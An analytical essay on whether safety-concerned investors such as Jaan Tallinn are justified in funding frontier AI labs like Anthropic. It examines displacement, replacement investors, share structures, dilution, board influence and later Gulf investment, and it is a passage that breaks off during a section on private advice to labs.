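# The "better me than a less scrupulous investor" justification for backing frontier AI labs

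## What does the argument claim?

Several people who believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe have put money into frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of their reasons is that the lab would get the money anyway, so it is better for it to come from someone who worries about safety. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009, said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (April 2023) that his philosophy as an investor was to "displace money that doesn't care".

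By then Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. He was an early backer and a director of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, and he led the first funding round at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause for six months. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. In the same Semafor interview in which he gave the argument its best-known wording, Tallinn said that "Plan A failed", meaning that the strategy had not worked. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has since told the BBC that AI training should pause.

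Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested alongside Tallinn in Anthropic's first funding round. Moskovitz also founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with his wife, Cari Tuna, and Holden Karnofsky. It gave OpenAI a grant instead of investing, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose "b-money" proposal anticipated Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round because he did not want to add to the danger or seem to approve of the company.

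### Rounds, stakes and votes

A young company raises money in a few separate funding rounds, in each of which it sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The early rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Usually one investor leads the round, negotiating the terms and often investing the most, and the others invest on the same terms. Anthropic's Series A raised $124 million. The Anthropic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists Tallinn, Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the participants.

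The investor gets shares in the company. The percentage of the company they represent falls whenever it issues new shares to other people, which is called dilution. Somebody with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it, but after the company sells 25 new shares to others, the same 10 shares make up 8%. The holding may well be worth more money than before, but it carries a smaller part of the vote.

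Voting shares let their holders vote on matters put to shareholders, most importantly who sits on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Non-voting shares give only a claim on the company's value. Board observers may attend board meetings, but only directors can vote at them. Smaller investors often come in through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools several people's money into one holding. The SPV's manager usually casts its votes, so an investor can own part of a lab and have no say in it.

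Anthropic shows how far ownership and control can come apart. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, went through the share classes that the company set out in October 2026, before it listed on the stock exchange:

- Class A, the kind the public can buy, has one vote per share, but all Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote.
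- Class F is a single share with the other 50.1%. A company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds it.
- Class N has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners, Amazon and Google among them.
- Class T is also a single share. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no ordinary financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the directors.

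The F and T shares control almost every decision but carry no claim on the company's profits. Amazon and Google have very large sums at stake and almost no vote. Any argument about who should own part of a lab therefore depends a good deal on whether that part carries votes or a claim on profits.

### The four premises

Spelled out, Tallinn's sentence becomes something like this:

1. **Displacement.** The lab will get the money anyway. If this investor stays out of the round, somebody else takes the place and the lab ends up with the same total.
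2. **Worse replacement.** That somebody would care less about safety.
3. **Influence.** Who the investor is changes what the lab does, and a safety-minded investor changes it for the better.
4. **No outweighing harm.** Investing does no harm large enough to cancel that gain.

So a safety-minded investor may invest. On a stronger version, such an investor ought to.

Displacement and worse replacement are factual claims about a round that never took place, so the evidence for them is indirect. It consists of who else was bidding, what those bidders did elsewhere, and how much the founders wanted them as investors. Displacement can also be partial, because a lab with more willing investors than it planned for can enlarge the round, in which case one more investor means somewhat more money. The plausibility of displacement also changes greatly over a company's life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic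 Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market filing, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The whole Series A was less than a tenth of one percent of the amount raised. No single investor's absence would have left Anthropic short of money in late 2026, but whether this was also true in 2021 is disputed.

The claim that the investor has influence is also factual, and it can be read ambitiously or modestly. On the ambitious reading, the investor gets the lab to act more safely than it otherwise would. On the modest one, the investor only leaves well-meaning founders alone and doesn't push for what a profit-hungry shareholder would want, such as faster releases. Displacing "money that doesn't care" could be worthwhile on either reading. Tallinn told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu in April 2026 that he did not think he could make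 a company do something it did not want to do. He also said he had deliberately not taken a board seat at Anthropic because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at places like the Future of Life Institute.

That answer is compatible with the modest reading but also raises a doubt about it. If a stake gives a careful holder no power to make the lab safer, it is unclear why the same stake would have given a careless holder the power to make it more dangerous. One possible reply is that founders may resist a shareholder who asks them to slow down but yield to one who asks for more revenue, because commercial pressure already pushes them toward revenue. This may be right, but it is a further claim about how labs behave, and an investor who relies on it needs some evidence.

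The "no outweighing harm" premise mixes fact and ethics. It depends on how much an investment speeds up a lab and how many engineers join because a respected safety advocate has invested, which are factual questions. It also depends on ethical judgments about which harms count and whether a gain in one place can offset a harm in another. The step from the four premises to the conclusion is also ethical, because it assumes that an investment should be judged against what would have happened otherwise. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in a dangerous enterprise, regardless of who else is willing, can accept every factual premise and still refuse to invest.

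It also matters whether the argument concludes that scrupulous investors may back these labs or that they ought to. Investors who claim only that they may are defending themselves against the charge of funding a technology they say could kill everyone. If they ought to, then Wei Dai did something wrong by staying out, since he left his place to someone who presumably cared less. Tallinn described his own philosophy to Semafor and did not accuse anyone. The stronger claim would also be an unusual duty, because following it has made people a great deal of money, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of its premises.

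### How the premises fit together

A little arithmetic shows how much weight displacement has to carry. Let *p* be the probability that another, less careful investor would have filled the place. Let *G* be the good that comes of having the safety-minded investor there instead. Let *D* be the net harm of the extra money if nobody would have filled it, and *C* whatever harm investing does in both cases, for example by lending the lab a good name. Then investing does more good than harm, in expectation, when

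*pG* > (1 − *p*)*D* + *C*

Suppose *C* is zero and the extra money would do four times as much harm as the investor's presence would do good. Then *p* must be above 0.8. If the ratio is nineteen to one, *p* must be above 0.95. So an investor who expects to have only a slight influence, and who thinks a richer lab is a serious danger, has to be nearly certain that someone else would have supplied the money, and thinking it probable is not enough.

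The size of the investment matters less than one might expect. A smaller stake probably buys less influence, but it also adds less money to the lab if no one else would have invested instead, so *G* and *D* may shrink together. *C* need not shrink with them, because a famous critic of AI companies who invests $50,000 may lend a lab nearly as much respectability as one who invests $5 million.

*D* can also be negative. An investor who thinks the lab is good for the world will be glad if their money adds to the lab's total funding, and doesn't need to displace another investor to justify investing. The argument is mainly for people who have doubts about the lab. Tallinn, for example, told Semafor that he was pleased to see Anthropic founded as a company focused on safety, but worried that "this is proliferation", one more competitor in a race that was already too fast.

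The displacement and influence premises are also in tension. A lab with ten offers for the same place does not need to promise any one investor anything. An investor whom the lab cannot easily replace can ask for a board seat or safety commitments. But for that investor the displacement premise is false, and staying out might have slowed the lab down. Both premises can hold if the influence does not come from bargaining. Perhaps the founders prefer shareholders who share their worries and listen to them by choice, or perhaps the investor only has to keep a pushier shareholder out. An investor who uses the argument should be able to say which of these applies.

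The argument applies less well to grants. A charity that accepts one donor's gift can generally accept the next donor's too, so a foundation's grant doesn't keep a worse donor out. A foundation that pays for a role in governance must therefore justify the grant mostly by the influence it gains. That influence must do enough good to make up for giving the lab money it might not otherwise have had.

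### Three claims that sound similar

People often defend an investment in a lab with one of three other claims, sometimes alongside this one. Each claim needs different evidence and can be true when the others are false.

The simplest is "my money makes no difference". Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, the month of CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Someone who now buys a hundred shares on the exchange buys them from another shareholder, and Anthropic receives nothing. Suppose that the other likely buyer was a pension fund with the same views on safety, that Anthropic is a reckless company, and that our buyer plans to spend any gains on themselves. The purchase makes no difference to the lab, but it also displaces no worse investor and gives the buyer no influence, since Class A holders cannot outvote the founders. At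 most, this shows that the purchase is harmless, which is no reason to make it. The displacement argument is meant to supply a reason, which requires the money to be interchangeable but not the investor. If "it makes no difference" means that nothing at all depends on whether I invest, it contradicts the influence premise.

A second claim is that it is better for this lab to lead than for a careless one to. This is the founders' argument, and it is about labs, whereas Tallinn's is about investors. Tallinn described one form of it to Hsu, saying that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, had for a time hoped to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use it to make the technology safe. In Tallinn's view, the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, joined in, because people and ideas move between the labs so freely that none of them is far ahead. Others reject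 the comparison itself. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin asked what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have built one.

Either argument, the founders' or the investor's, could be sound while the other fails. If a careful lab deserves to lead but all its prospective investors care equally about safety, none of them has a worse rival to displace. If the investor's premises hold at a reckless lab that nobody should want in the lead, they justify buying into that lab. They may even hold more firmly there, since careful investors are likely to be scarcer. Tallinn comes close to separating the two arguments in practice. He called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and added that he was not sure anyone should be doing such work.

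In practice, though, investors often borrow from the founders' argument. If they have to admit that their money added to what the lab would have raised anyway, or that investing gave the lab a useful endorsement, they can answer that helping this lab was good. That may be true, but the case for investing then rests on the lab's merits and no longer depends on whether a less scrupulous investor would have taken their place.

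The last of the three is "I will spend the profits well", the proceeds policy of investing in AI companies and giving the gains to AI safety, which Tallinn also follows. This requires no influence over the lab, so non-voting shares, a stake in an SPV or shares in a chipmaker would do. The policy could be good even if the investor's money added to the lab's total funding and the lab was careless, provided the grants did more good than the money did harm. The influence premise can likewise hold without this one. A director who talked a lab out of a dangerous release would have shown it to be correct, even if they spent all the profits on themselves.

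The two arguments also require different comparisons between the investor and the replacement. The argument about influence depends on how each would treat the lab, while the argument about the proceeds policy depends on what each would do with the profits. For example, a venture capital fund that pressed a lab for quick releases might be managing money for universities and pension schemes. It would then be the worse shareholder, but its profits would not go anywhere obviously disreputable.

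## Would a less scrupulous investor have filled the round?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, approached Tallinn and other potential investors in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced the Series A that Tallinn led, which was to pay for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems. The claim that the money would have come anyway if Tallinn had declined could mean several different outcomes, and only some of them help the argument.

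### What could have happened instead

Suppose a safety-minded investor stays out of a round. Then one of these things happens:

- A less scrupulous investor puts in the same sum on the same terms. The lab is exactly as rich as it would have been, and it has a worse shareholder.
- Another safety-minded investor puts in the same sum. The lab is as rich and the shareholder is as careful.
- The other participants, or people who already own shares, put in more. At Anthropic's Series A that would have meant larger sums from Moskovitz, McClave, Schmidt or the Center for Emerging Risk Research.
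- The lab gets its money on worse terms, or takes less now and starts its next round sooner.
- The round is smaller, and the lab does without.

The argument fully holds only if a less scrupulous investor would have put in the same amount. If another careful investor would have stepped in, the investment displaced someone with similar aims, and the lab would have behaved much the same either way. If existing backers would have put in more, the argument depends on how scrupulous they are. If the round would have been smaller, the safety-minded investor has increased the funding of a company they think may be dangerous.

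If the lab would otherwise have raised the money on worse terms, the case for investing is mixed. Founders who have to sell more of their company for the same money, or give a venture capital firm a board seat, have less control over it afterwards. An investor who spares them this does some good if the founders are careful people. But a lab that has to raise money again after nine months instead of eighteen also loses some time to fundraising, and somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may count that delay as a benefit of staying out.

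Even if a safety-minded investor fully displaces a less scrupulous one, the displaced investor can put the money into another lab. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Shutting a fund like that out of one Anthropic round might well leave the other two labs with somewhat more money. Anthropic's total would be unchanged, but the total for all frontier labs would be higher by roughly what the safety-minded investor put in. This worry was smaller in 2021, when a general venture fund that Anthropic turned away could easily have invested in a food delivery company instead.

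### Tallinn's account of 2021

In comments on LessWrong in 2025, Tallinn disputed the idea that AI would not happen, or not nearly as fast, without his money. He wrote that critics usually imply this when they ask why he invests in AI if it worries him, but that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. In most of the alternative worlds he can imagine, venture capital firms fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies that former OpenAI staff founded. When a critic suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without him and Moskovitz, Tallinn replied that it certainly would not have, and that it would have raised an equivalent sum, "perhaps even at a better valuation". He also tried to imagine the world in which he had declined to invest and did not find it obviously better, though he allowed that a difference might still emerge.

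He is about the best witness available, since the lead investor in a round usually has some idea of who else wants to be in it. He also has the strongest motive to believe what he says. "Not obviously better" is a modest claim, enough to answer the accusation that he did harm. The displacement argument requires that the world without his investment would have been worse, because if it would have been just as good, he kept nobody bad out.

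A round's valuation is the price it puts on the whole company, so it determines how large a share investors get for their money. Wei Dai remembers the Series A valuing Anthropic at $1 billion. At that price, $124 million buys about 12% of the company, whereas at $1.5 billion it would buy about 8%. So if venture firms really would have paid more, the founders gave up a larger share of their company to have Tallinn and the others as investors instead.

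Tallinn offered an explanation of why they might have done so. As he understood Amodei and the other founders, they did not want the venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in the company's initial strategy. This weakens the displacement argument, because founders who are willing to pay to avoid venture capital would respond to one careful investor's refusal by asking another careful investor before turning to a venture capitalist. They had others to ask. By Wei Dai's account, Anthropic had invited a number of people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which share an interest in the risks of advanced AI. Wei Dai's own refusal may therefore have made room for another of the invitees rather than for someone who cared less about those risks.

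Both of Tallinn's claims can be true if they are about different situations. If Tallinn alone had refused, the most likely replacements were Moskovitz with a bigger cheque or another name on the founders' list. If all the safety-minded investors had refused, the founders would have had to choose between venture capital and a smaller company, and Tallinn may well be right that they would have taken the venture capital. It is therefore much more believable that the group displaced a worse investor than that any one member did. This makes it harder for a member to justify their own decision to invest, unless they had reason to think that the others would follow them.

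The founders' preferences also affect the quality of the replacement. Presumably they would have picked the most patient venture firm willing to invest and bargained to limit its interference. If Tallinn displaced an investor, that investor would then differ less from him than a typical venture capitalist does.

It is also not always clear in advance which investors are scrupulous. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million Series B in 2022. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part, according to Anthropic's announcement. Bankman-Fried was then one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism and would have looked like a good replacement for Tallinn, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

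### Are early investors harder to replace?

The main factual objection to Tallinn's account came up in a discussion of Wei Dai's refusal to invest. One commenter told Wei Dai that his investment would have been trivial next to Anthropic's other funding, so he could have invested and stated his disagreements publicly. Another replied that this confuses the present with the past, because plenty of investors want to get in now, but early investors are far harder to replace and make a substantial difference. This commenter also raised objections about endorsement and about how owning a stake affects the investor, which do not depend on who else would have invested.

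The reply has a good deal of merit. Anthropic had no product in 2021, and its first revenue came less than three years before February 2026, according to Fortune. Fortune also dates the discovery of language models' "huge commercial potential" to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A company that broke away from OpenAI after that raised money in a different market, so its success with venture capitalists is weak evidence of how much they would have invested with Amodei in May 2021. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times passage that credits Moskovitz with having helped get the company off the ground. Moskovitz told the Times that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing". Neither statement suggests that anyone else would have supplied the money just as well.

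On the other hand, the founders seem to have completed the round within months. Eric Schmidt took part and isn't generally seen as part of the AI safety movement, so at least one investor from outside it was willing to fund the company. The critic had initially told Tallinn that Anthropic would have struggled without him. After hearing Tallinn's answer, the critic conceded that even in the year before ChatGPT, venture capitalists were probably interested enough for the company to raise a few hundred million dollars.

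Anthropic would probably have raised most of its $124 million anyway, but it is much less clear that the replacement money would have come from a less scrupulous investor. The founders were eager and had a good reputation, and several backers were willing to invest. These facts suggest that the money was replaceable, but they are also some evidence that the replacement would have come from another careful investor. People who defend an investment in this way tend to show that the money was replaceable and then assume that the replacement would have come from someone worse.

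Tallinn accepts that being able to point to "aligned" investors, meaning ones who shared the founders' concerns, may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. A venture firm could have invested as much money, but it would have had difficulty providing that help. So without Tallinn, the lab might have raised the same amount but found it harder to hire. For anyone who doubts that the lab should exist, this is a reason against his investing.

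### Putting numbers on it

The inequality in the previous section can be turned into a running balance, with everything measured in units of risk:

net benefit = *q*·*d* − (1 − *q*)·*a* − *e*

Here *q* (replacing *p*) is the chance that a worse investor would take your place, *d* (replacing *G*) is the risk avoided by having you there instead, *a* (replacing *D*) is the net risk added if the money would otherwise be missing, and *e* (replacing *C*) is the harm from endorsement and bias.

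This example uses the illustrative values *d* = 0.5, *a* = 3 and *e* = 0.1. Nobody has measured any of them, and the unit is arbitrary; it could be one chance in a million of catastrophe. If *q* is 0.9, the balance is 0.45 − 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.05, so investing is slightly better than staying out. If *q* is 0.8, the balance is 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.3. Lowering *q*, a guess about a round that never happened, by ten percentage points therefore turns a small gain into a loss six times as large. The break-even value of *q* is (*a* + *e*)/(*a* + *d*), or 3.1/3.5, which is about 0.89.

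Investors have trouble knowing their own *q* to within ten points. One who says "somebody else would almost certainly have done it" might mean 0.95 or 0.8 and not be able to tell which.

Some investors don't need to estimate *q*. Even at *q* = 1 the balance is only *d* − *e*, so if the harm from endorsement and bias is as large as the risk avoided, even certainty about the replacement won't help. Anybody who buys in through an SPV is probably in this position, since the company will barely notice who the SPV's investors are. Wei Dai recalls that the place he turned down was in an SPV.

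The formula also works if the lab enlarges its round. Suppose a worse investor would certainly take your place, but your interest leads the lab to raise more, so that 80% of your money displaces theirs and the other 20% is extra. If benefit and harm are roughly proportional to the sums invested, the calculation is the same as for *q* = 0.8, and the answer is again −0.3.

In one respect the formula is too hard on the investor. It has two outcomes, a worse investor or missing money, and so it treats a round that another careful investor would have filled as though the lab would have gone without. That can be repaired by giving the shortfall its own probability, *s*:

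net benefit = *q*·*d* − *s*·*a* − *e*

An investor might be 95% sure that the lab will get its money anyway, with a 50% chance that it comes from a worse investor and a 45% chance that it comes from another careful one. With the same illustrative values, the balance is 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0, so this investor is indifferent between investing and declining, despite being almost certain that the lab will be funded. If the money is completely certain, *q* only has to exceed *e*/*d*, or 0.2, and the argument is much easier to make.

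The second version seems fairer for 2021. On the evidence above, *s* was low, perhaps very low, and *q* for any single investor was well below 0.89. Whether the sum is positive then depends mostly on *d*, the investor's influence, and we can learn little about that from the funding history.

### From $124 million to $119.5 billion

The question looked quite different five years later, as the size of Anthropic's main announced rounds makes plain.

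| Date | Raised | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (Series A) | $124 million | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt |
| 2022 (Series B) | $580 million | Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn |
| September 2025 | $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion, at $380 billion | GIC and Coatue (leads), MGX, Founders Fund |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion, at $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leads) |
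| November 2026 (public offering and private sale) | $119.5 billion, at about $1.5 trillion | The public, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others |

Anthropic (2026) named seven firms that led or co-led its Series G and thirty more "significant" investors, including BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. None of the five investors named in the 2021 announcement is on the list. At the Series H, Anthropic (2026) reported that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, which is enough to cover the whole Series A.

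By then money was plentiful. "Private markets have been throwing dozens of billions of dollars at these companies," Angelo Bochanis of Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches share offerings, said in Fortune. Existing backers could also invest a great deal by themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, and Amazon committed up to $20 billion on top of a further $5 billion it had already paid.

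An investor who joins a popular round still doesn't fully displace another, because popular rounds grow. Two days before the Series G announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described a round that was to raise more than $20 billion. It closed at $30 billion. That total included part of what Microsoft and Nvidia had promised earlier, so not all the difference was new demand, but the round doesn't appear to have had a fixed size. The share sale in November worked in a similar way. Anthropic priced the shares above the range it had led investors to expect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and the banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million additional shares from the company, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. At $83 each, those shares came to about $12.2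 billion. A buyer in such an offering raises the price or the number of shares sold by a tiny amount, and may not displace any identifiable investor.

Some of the money in the large rounds was not new. The Series H included $15 billion that cloud computing companies had already committed, according to Quartz (2026). In November Google put about $10 billion into the private sale, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculated that Google and the chipmaker AMD together had turned $12.5 billion of earlier promises into cash. If either company had stayed out of the sale, Anthropic might well have received the same money from that company later, with conditions attached, rather than from a less scrupulous investor.

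In the formula, growth pushed the chance of a shortfall towards zero and shrank *a*, because a few million dollars makes little difference to a lab with $47 billion a year in sales. Both changes help the argument, but growth also shrank *d*. Thirty-seven named investors shared the Series G, and any small investor's effect on how the company treats safety must be minute. Harm from endorsement need not shrink at the same rate. The displacement premise was most doubtful in 2021, when a careful investor had the best chance of making a difference, and by the time it was most secure, displacing another investor had almost stopped mattering.

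### What the replacement looks like

Point Nine is a real investor to have in mind when imagining the less scrupulous one. It is a venture firm that mostly backs very young companies selling software to businesses. *Why We Invested in Anthropic* explains why the firm made an exception and joined Anthropic's Series G at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic had bought Vercept, a startup in which Point Nine held shares, and this gave the firm a chance to keep its position and add to it. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025. Software developers were switching to its models "in droves", the firm had noticed the improvement in its own work, and there were rumours of a much more capable model on the way.

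Safety is not among Point Nine's reasons for buying. The list isn't sinister, and most investors in most companies would give a similar one. But one of the reasons was a rumour that a much stronger model was coming soon, which would make a safety-minded investor nervous. The firm also observed that Anthropic would earn even more with more computing power. A shareholder who thinks this way would presumably welcome faster training and quicker releases, and dislike a long pause.

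Although Point Nine was pleased, its post contains no hint that it wanted a say in how Anthropic is run, and a small firm in a $30 billion round could hardly expect one. It does not resemble a replacement who would make reckless demands. An indifferent shareholder with little influence does less damage than the phrase "less scrupulous investor" suggests, so *d* should be modest.

Some of the larger late investors brought up safety themselves. Choo Yong Cheen, who runs private equity at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said in the Series G announcement that Anthropic was setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale", and that this would drive its long-term success. That is a commercial reason to value safety, and it would presumably weaken if safety began to cost more than it earned. But as long as safety and profit go together, GIC and Tallinn might want much the same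 things from the company.

### The Gulf money memo

The clearest case of Anthropic taking money from investors it had regarded as worse came in 2025. In 2024 the company had declined Saudi investment on national security grounds. In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that without access to it, staying at the frontier would be substantially harder for Anthropic.

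The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei accepted that taking investment from Gulf states would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and he wanted the investments to be "purely financial" so that they gave investors no leverage over the company. He also blamed competition. Other AI companies were gaining an advantage by moving closer to the Gulf states, and because the industry had not agreed to refuse together, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". An investor who says that the money will come anyway is making much the same argument, that holding back alone achieves little if others won't do the same.

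Gulf investment followed fairly quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor in its $13 billion round. This opened what Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored. MGX, whose chairman is the Emirati national security adviser, co-led the Series G, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported, and then took part in the Series H.

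So the careful investors of 2021 bought in before this capital arrived, but they did not keep it out of Anthropic. The company's management decided to turn down Saudi money in 2024 and to accept Qatari money a year later, and nothing in the reports suggests that the makeup of the early shareholders settled either decision. Investing in an early round does not keep others out of later ones, and early shares can be resold. An Emirati firm bought into Anthropic when the bankrupt FTX sold its stake.

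Amodei also wrote that he feared the implicit promise of investing in future rounds would give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. Any investor able to fund the next round would have that power. Tallinn could take up room in a $124 million round, but he could not replace a fund with tens of billions of dollars when Anthropic came to need that much. If a feared investor's influence comes from money it might invest later, buying the shares it would have bought earlier does not remove that influence.

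The memo is also some evidence against the displacement premise. Amodei thought in July 2025 that if Anthropic refused one region's money, it could not easily get the same amount elsewhere. If he was right, capital was scarce at that scale, and a large enough investor would have added to the total. He now looks too pessimistic, since revenue grew enormously and the November 2026 sale alone raised more than the $100 billion he had hoped to find in the Gulf, though he could not have known this at the time. But MGX reportedly contributed only hundreds of millions of dollars to the Series G, a few percent of the round at most, and with so many other firms investing, Anthropic could surely have replaced it.

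The early investors may have given Anthropic a few years in which it did not need venture firms or sovereign funds and could decide how to govern itself. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust before Qatar's fund invested, and a company can offer "purely financial" terms more easily when its rules are already in place. This supports the argument only if those years would have gone differently with venture capitalists as shareholders, and if the careful investors, or at least their patience, were part of the reason for the difference.

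## How can a stake become influence over safety?

In the formula from the last section, the case for an early investment depended mostly on *d*, the risk that the lab avoids because a careful investor holds the shares. Holding them reduces risk only if the investor gets the lab to do something differently, such as testing a model for longer or holding back a release. Startup investors have several ways to try this.

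### Votes

Shareholders elect directors and vote on selling the company or changing its founding documents, but they do not vote on training runs or release dates. Even a large voting stake therefore affects safety mainly through the directors it helps to elect. It has no effect if the other shareholders outvote the investor, and an early investor's share of the vote falls with every funding round.

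Suppose someone holds 10% of a lab and never buys another share. The lab goes through five more rounds, and in each it issues new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company. Existing holders keep 85% of their previous percentage each time, so after five rounds the investor has

10% × 0.85⁵ ≈ 4.4%

Over five rounds, the holding falls from 10% to 8.5%, 7.2%, 6.1%, 5.2% and 4.4%. The founders' percentage shrinks at the same rate. The original shareholders together still hold 52% after four rounds, but only 44% after five, when the newcomers become the majority. So an investor who counts on voting with like-minded founders can be outvoted even if none of them sells. Founders can prevent this by giving themselves a special share that new issues do not dilute, like the one Lichtenberg says Anthropic's founders hold. But then the founders control the outcome, and the investor's votes matter even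 less.

Investors can often negotiate the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage of the company. In this example that means buying a tenth of every round, which would have taken $3 billion for Anthropic's Series G in February 2026 and another $6.5 billion for its Series H three months later.

Holders of non-voting shares have no vote to dilute. Allocations, a firm that administers pooled investments, cites court disclosures from early 2025 indicating that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting control, board seat or board observer seat. According to Tallinn, FTX's Series B shares were also non-voting. Founders like to sell such shares because they can raise money without giving up control.

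An SPV can have the same effect even if the shares it holds carry votes, because the manager usually casts them. Some SPVs let each member direct a portion of the vote, but the one that Wei Dai declined to join did not. A safety-minded member would have to persuade the manager, who may care only about the members' profits.

### Board seats and contracts

A board seat gives an investor much more influence than a small block of votes. Directors see the budget and strategy, question the chief executive and can vote to replace that person. Open Philanthropy obtained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 with a grant. But a single director can be in a permanent minority. Directors also owe their duties to the company, not to whoever appointed them, so a director at an ordinary company would be on weak legal ground if they opposed a profitable release purely because their backer feared AI. Directors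 have more room at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly.

The seat may not last, either. Later investors want seats, and founders who want to keep the board small will ask an early backer to step down. The backer may also have outside commitments that conflict with a director's duties, which is why Tallinn did not take a seat at Anthropic.

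Board observers can usually join in the discussion, but the directors can ask them to leave for sensitive items. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said that OpenAI would keep briefing it through regular meetings of OpenAI's backers, according to a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs by staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator. A company that has put billions of dollars into a lab doesn't need an observer to stay informed, but a small investor who loses the seat might hear very little.

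Instead of sitting on the board, an investor can propose someone they trust. This avoids the investor's own conflicts of interest and may bring in someone who knows more about AI safety. Such a director can stay on after the investor has sold, but is free to disagree with the investor and can be replaced by whoever has the votes. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most directors, so investors there can do little beyond suggesting names.

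Investors can also write veto rights into the contract. Startups usually sell them preferred shares, which bar the company from doing certain things without their consent, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank above theirs. In principle, a safety-minded investor could add a term barring the lab from releasing a model until outside experts have tested it. Cloud companies have won contract terms that affect releases, though for commercial reasons. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud service.

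Small investors would struggle to get a safety veto, and keeping it would be even harder. Such a veto normally requires the company to get consent from holders of a majority of the preferred shares, so a small holder cannot block a decision alone. The lead investor in the next funding round can insist on new terms, and preferred shares generally convert to common shares when a company goes public, which ends the vetoes. The clause would also need a definition of adequate testing that still made sense several generations of models later.

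### Information and private advice

Larger investors in a startup commonly have a right to see its accounts, which show how fast a lab is spending money but not whether its latest model deceives the people testing it. Cloud partners have seen much more. According to the FTC report, one saw weekly revenue trends, and the partnerships gave cloud companies access to model specifications and development methods. Most of this is confidential, so an investor who learns of a danger may be able to raise it only with the managers who already know.

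Investors without formal rights can still advise a lab privately if its chief executive will listen. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 shows unusually clearly how this works. The department wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its model, Claude, be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its sales to any business with military contracts.

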